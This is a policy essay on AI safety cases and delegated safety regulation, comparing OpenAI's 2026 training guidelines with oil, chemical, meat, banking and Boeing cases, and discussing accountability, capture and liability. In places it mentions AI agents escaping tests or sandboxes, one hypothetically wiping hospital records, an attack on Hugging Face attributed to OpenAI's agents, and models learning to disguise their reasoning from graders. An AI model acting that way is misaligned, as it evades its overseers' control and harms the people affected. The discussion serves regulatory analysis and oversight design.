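Safety cases moved from research papers into company practice during 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included them in their safety frameworks. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines on using them to decide whether to continue training a model. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

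The documentation would cover three kinds of safeguard: alignment training, meant to make the model behave as its developers intend; containment, which limits what the model can reach; and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it.

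卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review each case:

1. The team running the training writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
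4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected training.

The guidelines answer several of the criticisms above better than any of the three American state laws. The dissent report addresses confirmation bias, and the focus on training addresses the York researchers' complaint that AI safety cases start too late. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and do not cover OpenAI's internal use of a model or its release to the public. A company that followed them would still need another argument that the model is safe before letting anyone use it.

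The process also depends on employees feeling free to disagree. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, report that two employees told top executives months before the July attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives ignored them. A formal dissent report would have improved on this by requiring somebody to reply, but the people with the veto are senior leaders of the company that wants to finish the training.

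By October OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped write an early paper on safety cases for AI systems that scheme against their developers. Whatever the reason they were fired, the next employee who has to write a dissent report may be more careful about what it says.

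OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from the inside. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share, Hindustan Times reports. A company may have good reasons to hide security details, but a regulator that depended on such a report would not know whether the redacted material supported the conclusion.

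On 18 November OpenAI said that new processes, including safety cases, were slowing its releases. Its decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its own advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. So the company still writes the case, reviews it and makes the decision. Its September guidelines would let auditors check a safety case, but auditors have no veto.

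A proposal from OpenAI's leaders goes further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what role governments might have.

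OpenAI wants to base the thresholds for requiring a new safety case partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that the company's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A regulator that relied on them might not be able to tell when a developer owed it a new safety case. Someone would have to specify a common measurement that the regulator could repeat.

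### Whether safety cases work

Safety cases date from 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally adopted them, but there is little evidence that they improve safety. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective and worth their cost. The lack of evidence for safety cases is therefore common, and critics who prefer detailed rules would have trouble proving that those rules work better.

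Good evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare and industries usually adopt safety cases as part of a larger reform. When Britain introduced them for offshore oil, for instance, it also changed the regulator. An improvement afterwards might come from the safety cases, the new regulator or companies' fear of another disaster.

Proposed methods for calculating how confident a reviewer should be in a safety case's conclusion have the same weakness. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and seldom test the method with a controlled experiment or a historical study. So if a developer told a regulator that it was 99 per cent confident in its safety case,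 the regulator would have no proven way to check the figure.

Researchers could measure reviewers' ability to find flaws much more cheaply than they could measure the effect of safety cases on accidents. A government could commission 40 safety cases for imaginary or retired AI systems, ask experts to put a serious flaw in 20 of them, and give all 40 to reviewers who didn't know which were flawed. If the reviewers caught ten of the 20, the true rate for flaws of that kind would probably lie between 27 and 73 per cent. That range is wide, but it would rule out a catch rate of one tenth. The organisers could also compare reviewers who only read the document with reviewers who could test the model, and compare how often reviewers caught false claims and missing hazards. Reviewers could do better in this test than in real reviews, because the experts could only omit hazards they already knew about.

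## What happened when firms wrote their own safety practices in other industries

Governments let firms choose their own safety practices long before anyone regulated AI. Five unusually well-documented cases, involving oil platforms, toxic chemicals, meat, bank loans and airliners, give mixed evidence of what firms do with that freedom. Only the oil companies wrote safety cases in the strict sense. The other firms wrote plans, built risk models or certified their own designs, but in every case a firm's employees made decisions that officials might otherwise have made.

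### Oil platforms in the North Sea

Britain used safety cases on land, starting with nuclear power, before it extended them to oil platforms. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. The European Community responded with a directive in 1982, and from 1984 Britain required its most dangerous chemical sites to submit safety reports. Offshore operators still worked under detailed rules enforced by the Department of Energy.

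On 6 July 1988 gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform that Occidental Petroleum operated in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. The platform had a permit system to prevent this mistake, but the staff didn't follow it properly. A government inspector had visited the month before and missed the problem.

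Cullen wanted to replace most of the detailed rules because they prescribed solutions instead of objectives and lagged behind the technology. They also encouraged operators to treat compliance as sufficient, even though nobody had to examine how the hazards on a platform might combine. He wanted each operator to examine this and show the results to a regulator, but he also wanted to keep some detailed rules. He recommended moving the regulation of offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

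Under regulations that Parliament approved in 1992, the operator of a British offshore platform identifies the major hazards, chooses the safeguards and writes the safety case. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) must accept the safety case before the platform can operate. The HSE kept some control over how much risk was acceptable. For example, it expected operators to show that an accident would make a platform's emergency refuge unusable less than once in 1,000 years.

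The HSE measures the results mainly by counting injuries and leaks of oil and gas. Reported leaks fell over the next two decades, though not steadily. The HSE recorded 61 of the more serious leaks in 2008–09 and 85 in 2009–10, a jump about twice as large as chance alone would typically produce. The rate of deaths and major injuries rose from 106 to 192 per 100,000 workers over the same two years. Between 2004 and 2007, the HSE inspected nearly 100 installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found that many operators were neglecting the maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

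These figures can't establish how much safety cases helped. The HSE's database of leaks began in October 1992, only months before the regulations took effect, so there is hardly any earlier record to compare with. There was also no group of British platforms without safety cases for comparison. The regulator changed too, and Cullen's criticism of the old inspections suggests that better inspectors might have reduced accidents even under the old rules.

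### Toxic chemicals in 14 American states

The best comparison between firms with and without such a duty comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws on toxic chemicals that required each plant to review its production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk. The states didn't prescribe a method or a target. In Massachusetts, a state-licensed planner had to certify each plan, but the firm didn't have to carry it out.

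Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in the states that passed these laws with changes elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes an earlier version of this research, which put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds relative to comparable facilities.

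A comparison group is important because pollution was falling anyway. Massachusetts partly credited its law with an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states did better than the national average, including some without a comparable law. Looking only at Massachusetts would probably overstate the law's effect.

Bennear's data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their own releases. A plant can therefore improve its figures by polluting less or by reporting less. Closer monitoring doesn't always reveal which happened. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Total pounds are also a crude measure of danger, since a pound of one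 chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another. A state that passed a planning law may also have become stricter in other ways at the same time.

The improvement may not last. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* covers techniques that plants adopted voluntarily between 1991 and 2001. It estimates that each new technique reduced releases substantially, but that the effect disappeared within four to five years, so plants had to keep adopting new ones to keep their releases down. The paper did not test planning laws, but the effect of a plan that a plant writes once and files away would presumably fade at least as fast.

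Coglianese and Nash discuss four studies of attempts to improve firms' environmental management, including Bennear's, and the effects range from clearly positive to nonexistent. In one federal programme, about 300 metal-finishing firms reported less environmental damage than in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme started in 1998. Coglianese and Nash think governments should consider such methods more seriously, but doubt that the results are large or reliable enough to depend on.

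Massachusetts hoped its plants would find savings through planning, an advantage that planning laws would often lack in AI. Some AI safeguards do benefit the developer, such as those that stop an agent from deleting a customer's files. But if a company finds that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, acting on that finding mostly means spending money or delaying a release.

### Meat and fish

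In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to write hazard-analysis plans. Each plant charts its production process and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage. It then chooses the points where it can control each hazard, sets a limit for each point, and decides how to monitor that point and what to do when something goes wrong. A plant that cooks chicken might choose its oven as a control point, set a minimum temperature, record the temperature of every batch, and hold back any that falls short.

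Department inspectors were present in every plant, but plants could use their plans without getting them approved first. The inspectors could check whether a plant was following its plan, but most could not judge whether the plan was any good. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, just under 1 per cent of the total. It found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 the hazard analysis was incomplete. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it might take up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

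Fish processors had even less supervision. The Food and Drug Administration inspected them once a year and usually examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. After three years, most fish processors still had safety plans that broke the rules. Canada, which had more money for inspection, required its fish processors to get their plans approved in advance.

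Coglianese and Lazer explain that a plant may leave out a hazard it knows about because it gains little by listing one that inspectors are unlikely to find, particularly if the hazard would be expensive to fix. The regulation relies on the firm's knowledge of its own process, but the firm can also use that knowledge to judge which hazards it can omit without being caught.

Contamination fell even though almost all the plans in the sample were seriously flawed. The department's tests found between 10 and 60 per cent less *Salmonella* than before, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven main food-borne bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. An incomplete plan may still be much better than none. But the same 1996 rule also limited how often *Salmonella* could appear in a plant's products, and the department took its own samples to check, so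 plants had a reason to reduce contamination whether or not their plans were any good.

Comparing contamination before and after the rule can't separate these explanations, because every plant faced both requirements. Later results suggest that the government's testing mattered. The department found *Salmonella* in 11.5 per cent of its samples from young chickens in 2002 and in 16.3 per cent in 2005, although plants had hazard-analysis plans throughout. In 2006 it announced closer testing of plants with poor results, and by 2008 the figure was 7.3 per cent. The department cautions that it did not design these samples to estimate contamination nationally, so some of the change could come from differences in which plants it tested.

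### Bank loans in Germany

Banking is the most worrying case for supporters of delegation, because the firms knew more than their regulator and apparently used that knowledge to make their risks look smaller. A bank must fund part of each loan with capital, which is money from its shareholders that absorbs losses if borrowers don't repay. Shareholders usually want the bank to hold less capital than the public would like, because governments often rescue failing banks.

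Under an international agreement called Basel II, which took effect in 2007, large banks could choose their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then converted that estimate into a capital requirement. Before the supervisor would approve a model, the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to check the model against actual defaults every year. In a sample of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose this approach. Some large banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

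In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether the banks estimated default risk honestly. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new system and some under the old one. Banks estimated default risk for both, but the estimate affected capital requirements only under the new system. Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved the loan to the new system. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default in the next year.

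Banks' estimates of default risk for the same borrower in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical loan, that reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. The table shows how much capital banks needed for every €100 of unsecured lending, based on their reported estimates and on actual default rates.

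| Reported chance of default in a year | Capital needed on the bank's estimate | Capital needed on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed an extra €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent more than they had to hold against these loans.

The evidence suggests that the banks knew loans under the new system were riskier than they reported. The models used for these loans were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, but they underestimated the overall risk. Banks also charged more interest on these loans, 8.8 per cent on average against 7.9 per cent, while reporting lower risks for them. Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain, gave lower risk estimates for the same firm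 than better-capitalised banks did.

The supervisors' checks had some effect. Banks did not reduce their estimates for existing loans when they moved them to the new system, perhaps because supervisors would have noticed. The problem was worse in loans they made after the reform. A model's inputs can include subjective judgements, such as how well a borrower is managed, so a bank could get a lower estimate from an approved model by overlooking bad news. The problem was also smaller for borrowers with an outside credit rating, which supervisors could compare with the bank's estimate. But only 0.1 per cent of the firms had such a rating, so this result is tentative.

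Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they discuss other explanations, including models that failed unintentionally and supervisors who were too close to the banks. Their data cover 2008 to 2012, a period that includes a severe recession, but the recession can't easily explain the main result because it affected the same borrowers under both systems. They don't calculate whether the reform was harmful overall. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that didn't, and some of that lending was presumably useful.

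### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered a new automatic system, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. American officials had certified the plane, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let private engineers check designs on its behalf. Since 2009 it has authorised Boeing to run a unit that does this, staffed by Boeing employees who are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The unit had about 1,500 members and was supervised by an FAA office of about 45. By the end of the 737 MAX's certification, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA wrote the safety standards and kept the power to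 refuse approval.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the plane's horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it raised this to 2.5 degrees, but FAA specialists didn't get a full account of the change. A 2019 review of the certification by aviation authorities from the United States and nine other jurisdictions found that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments. The FAA's staff knew too little about the system to assess it independently.

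Boeing also relied on the poor assumption that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as a familiar problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure, which would have set off several other alarms at once. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a committee of the US House of Representatives reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012. He considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

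Boeing had a financial incentive to understate the importance of MCAS. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the new one without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. The House committee also cites a 2016 survey in which 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. Peter Ladkin had asked in 2014 why bias did not badly affect such engineers. In this case their loyalties apparently did some harm, although commercial pressure differs from confirmation bias.

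The FAA's own judgement was poor even when it had better information. After the first crash, it estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The official investigations detail what went wrong, but they can't show that FAA engineers would have caught the problem if they had done all the work themselves. An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that delegation was sound in general and that the FAA should improve it instead of abandoning it. The safety record gives that conclusion some support, since American airlines, flying mostly planes certified with a lot of delegated work, had only one passenger death in an accident between March 2009 and the end of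 2018.

### Three features that separate the cases

Three things help explain why delegation went better in some industries than in others: how soon anyone could measure the outcome, whether a firm gained by understating its risks, and whether the checker had knowledge from outside the firm. The ratings in the table are an interpretation.

| Case | Could anyone measure outcomes soon? | Did understating risk pay? | Did the checker have independent knowledge? |
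|---|---|---|---|
| Oil platforms | Leaks and injuries, yes; major explosions, no | Sometimes, by avoiding repairs and shutdowns | Some, from its own inspections |
| Toxic chemicals | Every year, but plants reported their own | Little, where plants could ignore their plans | Little |
| Meat | Within days or weeks | Yes, by leaving out costly hazards | Yes on contamination, little on the plans |
| German banks | Within a few years for most loans | Yes, directly | Little that supervisors used |
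| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Yes, by avoiding training costs | Very little on MCAS |
| Frontier AI | Failed safeguards, yes; catastrophes, no | Yes, if a high rating brings delay or costly safeguards | Some in the UK and EU, less in the American states |

AI has the first feature for some risks but not for others. A tester can find out within days how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and a company that watches its agents closely can quickly find out when one escapes from a test. These results are like *Salmonella* samples. But nobody can take similar samples of pandemics or of AI systems that humans can no longer control.

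German supervisors could compare banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults, but this comparison was weakest for the safest group of loans, where banks understated the risk most. Banks reported an average default risk of about 0.06 per cent a year for these loans, and the true rate was 0.53 per cent. A bank with 200 such loans would expect about one default a year at the true rate and one every eight years at the reported rate. The bank could plausibly call a single default bad luck, so its supervisor would need several years of data, or data from several banks, to be confident that the estimates were wrong. AI catastrophes are meant to be far rarer than these defaults, so it would be even harder to check developers' risk estimates this way.

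AI is close to banking on the second feature, because in both industries the firm produces a risk estimate and a rule restricts the firm if the estimate is high. If a developer must delay a release by two months whenever its model scores above a threshold, it has the same reason to want a low score as a bank has to want a low estimate. It can get one without lying, for instance by giving the model less time or fewer tools during the test. Removing the restriction isn't a solution, because it is often what makes the safety rule worth having. A regulator could instead get a second estimate from someone who doesn't gain from a low one, which is how Behn and colleagues detected the problem in Germany. Their data came from the German central bank, which helped supervise the banks, so a shortage of data wasn't the main obstacle to detecting the problem.

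The feature a government can change most easily is how much the regulator knows independently of the firms. Contamination fell in meat plants, where the department took its own samples, even though it reviewed few of the plans. In Gujarat, false audit reports fell sharply when an agency repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the European Commission can gather some information themselves. California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on developers' documents, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's for MCAS.

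### Why rare catastrophes weaken the comparison

The encouraging results in these industries are mostly about frequent harms. A method that reduces leaks, toxic releases or *Salmonella* may do nothing to prevent a disaster with different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on ordinary workplace injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had relied too much on injury rates, which are a poor measure of explosion risk. Similarly, an AI developer could reduce everyday misuse by 90 per cent without making its agents any easier to control.

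A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence. No installation in British waters had an accident as deadly as Piper Alpha in the 30 years after the safety-case regulations took effect. But if such accidents would have happened once every 20 years on average under the old system, and safety cases made no difference, the chance of 30 years without one would still have been about 22 per cent. The record is therefore mildly reassuring, and it took three decades to collect. AI developers replace their models several times a year, so a good record for one model would be weak evidence about the next.

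There are also too few AI developers for a study like Bennear's. She could compare thousands of plants in states with planning laws to thousands in states without them. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they sell the same models almost everywhere. If California required a safeguard and Texas did not, the developers would probably adopt it in both states or in neither.

Famous disasters can mislead too, because investigators blame whichever system was in place. Piper Alpha exploded under detailed rules, and Cullen recommended giving operators more responsibility. The 737 MAX crashed after the FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing, and Congress responded by tightening control over the Boeing unit that did this work. The Nimrod crash similarly damaged the reputation of safety cases. In each case, the people checking safety had not looked hard enough, which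 can happen under any system.

Offshore regulators partly compensate for having few disasters to study by counting gas leaks, because engineers understand how a leak causes an explosion and roughly how often it does. An AI regulator could likewise count escaped agents and failed safeguards, and a rising number would be a good reason to investigate. But nobody yet knows how often such incidents would lead to a catastrophe, so the regulator could not use a falling number to estimate how safe the systems are.

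## Who answers when the chosen practices fail

The inquiries into Piper Alpha, the Nimrod and the 737 MAX explained how people died, but such explanations don't settle who has to answer for the deaths. In 2007 the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between a decision-maker and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The decision-maker has to explain and justify the decision, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may face consequences.

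A developer that gives officials a 300-page safety case they can't follow has explained itself without being held to account. The US Congress may face this difficulty in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that they are promising to investigate technology companies, including AI developers. Congressional committees can compel executives to testify, but their members will need expert staff to judge whether a confident explanation is sound.

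### A failed rule and a failed safety case

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and wipes a hospital's records. Under detailed rules, the regulator would have told the developer which sandbox to use. Under safety-case regulation, the developer would have chosen the sandbox and argued that it was good enough, and the regulator would have agreed. The table shows what the developer and the regulator would have to explain under each approach.

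| | The regulator's rule failed | The approved safety case failed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has to explain | Whether it complied, and whether it knew the rule was inadequate | Why it thought the sandbox was enough, and what it left out |
| The regulator has to explain | Why it chose that sandbox and didn't update the rule | Why it accepted the argument |
| The developer's easiest excuse | It did what the law required | The regulator approved it |
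| The regulator's easiest excuse | The experts it consulted agreed | The developer didn't tell it everything |

Whether regulators or developers choose the practices, each can blame the other when those practices fail, but victims can sue a company much more easily than a government. In 1973 a fire in the toilet of a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board. The airline, Varig, and victims' relatives sued the US government, arguing that officials had certified a waste bin that broke their own fire-safety rules. The Supreme Court rejected the claims in 1984. It held that the officials' decision to rely on the manufacturer and carry out spot checks was a policy choice, and that nobody could sue over such a choice. An official who writes a bad rule may lose their job, and a minister may lose an election, but the victims will probably get nothing from either. Leaving the choice to developers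 therefore helps accountability in one way, because victims can more easily sue whoever made it.

A safety case can also make blame more precise, because it breaks the developer's reasoning into separate claims. If the developer never installed the sandbox it described, or left out a test in which an agent escaped, the developer is at fault. If the safety case openly relied on an untested assumption, the regulator should have objected. In the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave could trace faults in this way, and he criticised ten people by name, from the Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems and QinetiQ.

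Blame was harder to assign after the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to avoid prosecution on a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors also charged one Boeing pilot with deceiving the agency, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's documents had described the MCAS flight-control software piecemeal, so it was hard to show who had known enough to correct the FAA. Delegation seems to make it clear who is to blame only when the record shows who made each claim and who relied on it.

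### Companies with public power

When a law gives a company a broad duty and leaves it to work out the details, the company is doing a job that a government agency would otherwise do. In *Regulation as Delegation*, Bamberger (2006) compares this to the US Congress passing a vague statute and letting an agency fill in the details. Agencies given that power must show that their decisions are rational, respond to the law's public goals, and can be reviewed by someone else. Bamberger argues that companies exercising similar discretion should meet similar conditions.

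A developer deciding how much help with biological weapons from its model is too much would have to meet Bamberger's conditions by considering the relevant evidence, choosing the threshold to protect the public rather than its release date, and leaving a record that lets an outsider reconstruct the choice. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a danger tier may well be rational, but an outsider would struggle to review it.

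Bamberger is mainly worried about well-meaning companies. To work efficiently, a company divides tasks among teams, gives them goals and develops routines that filter out information the teams don't seem to need. Those routines can filter out warnings too. An engineer whose job is to finish a training run on time may dismiss a few odd network requests as noise, and the security team may never see them. Nobody has decided to accept the risk, so a later investigator may find no decision to review.

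Threatening a fine does little to prevent such a failure, because nobody was weighing the fine against the cost of a safeguard. Bamberger gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that badly underestimated its risks although two Nobel-winning economists helped lead it. He also cites a survey of corporate directors after the collapse of the energy company Enron, in which 45.9 per cent said their organisations had no formal process for identifying risk and another 17 per cent weren't sure.

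He proposes three kinds of remedy:

- A regulator can direct the attention of particular people inside a company to particular risks. Bamberger sees promise in parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law passed after Enron, which among other things makes chief executives personally certify financial reports. An AI law could make a named executive certify that somebody has investigated every unexplained attempt by an agent to reach the internet.
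- Outside monitors can work with a company closely enough to notice what its routines miss, much as embedded evaluators are supposed to.
- The regulator can act as a teacher, passing on what it has learned from one company to the others.

These remedies address a company's honest failure to see a danger, and Bamberger doesn't claim that they would stop a company that deliberately hides one. His comparison with agencies is also imperfect, because an agency has no shareholders and people who object to its decisions can often challenge them in court using a public record. A developer's records are private unless a law requires disclosure, so calling its discretion "public power" changes little on its own.

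### Who reviews the reviewer

A regulator that approves safety cases has to answer for its approvals too. Reviewing safety cases can involve secrecy, inconsistent judgement and undue favours. To limit these problems, Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits.

Published guidance is the easiest remedy, and makes it harder for officials to invent a new objection for a company they dislike. To judge whether officials applied the guidance fairly, outsiders also need the regulator's reasons for each decision, including which claims it doubted and why it eventually accepted them. A regulator could publish most of this without revealing how to get around a safeguard.

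An audit could go further by examining the confidential material, but it would have to look at the regulator's reasons as well as its decisions. If a regulator approved nine of ten cases from one company and five of ten from another, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven, even if the cases were equally good and the regulator treated both companies fairly. The auditors could learn more by giving a second panel the same cases without the companies' names and comparing the two sets of reasons. But there are so few frontier developers that a specialist might guess who wrote each case.

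ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration is regularly blocking the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, a company can't show that officials treated it worse than a rival, and the public can't check whether officials blocked the right models. Secret review can therefore be unfair to developers as well as too lenient with them.

### Two routes to capture

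Companies that want to influence a rule usually need to succeed only once, and a victory helps the whole industry for years. In the United States, however, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and respond to comments, so rivals and campaigners can see the rule before it takes effect. Case-by-case review gives companies many smaller chances to influence the regulator, mostly in private. Competitors would resent a favour to one developer, but they may never find out about it.

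Capture can also make rules stricter. A requirement that costs $50 million per model would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned of something like this in September 2026, when he spoke of "moat digging". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

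Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for a waiver so that rivals could discuss slowing down. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, also objected to letting a small group of commercially aligned companies write the rules, though Cohere competes with those companies and so has an interest too. The large developers also disagreed about the waiver, which OpenAI's chief lobbyist thought was not needed to talk about safety.

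His suspicion applies to safety cases as well as rules, because they usually cost developers more. A law can reduce the problem by exempting small companies, as Hassabis's proposal would, but a small company with a very dangerous model would not be reviewed.

### When liability works better than regulation

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants to rely on courts to make developers careful. In FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he tells a congressional committee that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He also says the AI companies are asking for an exemption, but FedScoop's examples only partly support that claim. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, but the waiver Amodei had asked for was from antitrust law and would not stop victims from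 suing.

A week later, Bessent said that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Indonesian report *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026). This principle is sensible because software can't be fined, but it doesn't settle whether the prospect of paying damages would make management careful enough.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

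Liability works well if companies know more than regulators, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will use its own knowledge to prevent them. This supports liability for frontier AI, at least where preventing accidents depends on knowledge of a developer's own systems.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so the court doesn't have to judge its safety practices. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless, so the court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. That is close to what a regulator does when it reviews a safety case. The court knows what went wrong and can order the developer to produce documents, but it may have less technical expertise than the regulator.

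A company held liable for a disaster can't lose more than it owns. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so a disaster that killed 800,000 people would cost about $10 trillion. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing such a disaster, and could halve the risk by spending $4 billion a year. The safeguard would save society an average of $5 billion a year, but it would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $500 million a year, because the developer can't lose more than its $1 trillion. It therefore wouldn't buy the safeguard even if courts worked perfectly.

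Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

To get around this, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. If a fault caused 1,000 accidents for every $10 trillion disaster, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for each accident, an amount a large developer could pay.

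No court knows the true ratio, which might be one in 1,000 or one in a million. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual harm. If an accident did $10 million of damage, $10 billion in punitive damages would be 1,000 times the compensation. Legislators might have to change the law to allow that, and the new law could still face a constitutional challenge.

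A developer may escape a lawsuit because victims don't know which model an attacker used, or whether AI was involved at all. If victims can trace the harm to the developer only a quarter of the time, a developer able to pay in full can expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes. The company may also blame the criminal who misused its model, or no longer exist by the time the harm appears. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, but a less forthcoming company might have kept quiet. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, which would help victims who know whom to sue. In the worst disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control, there might be no working court to hear the case.

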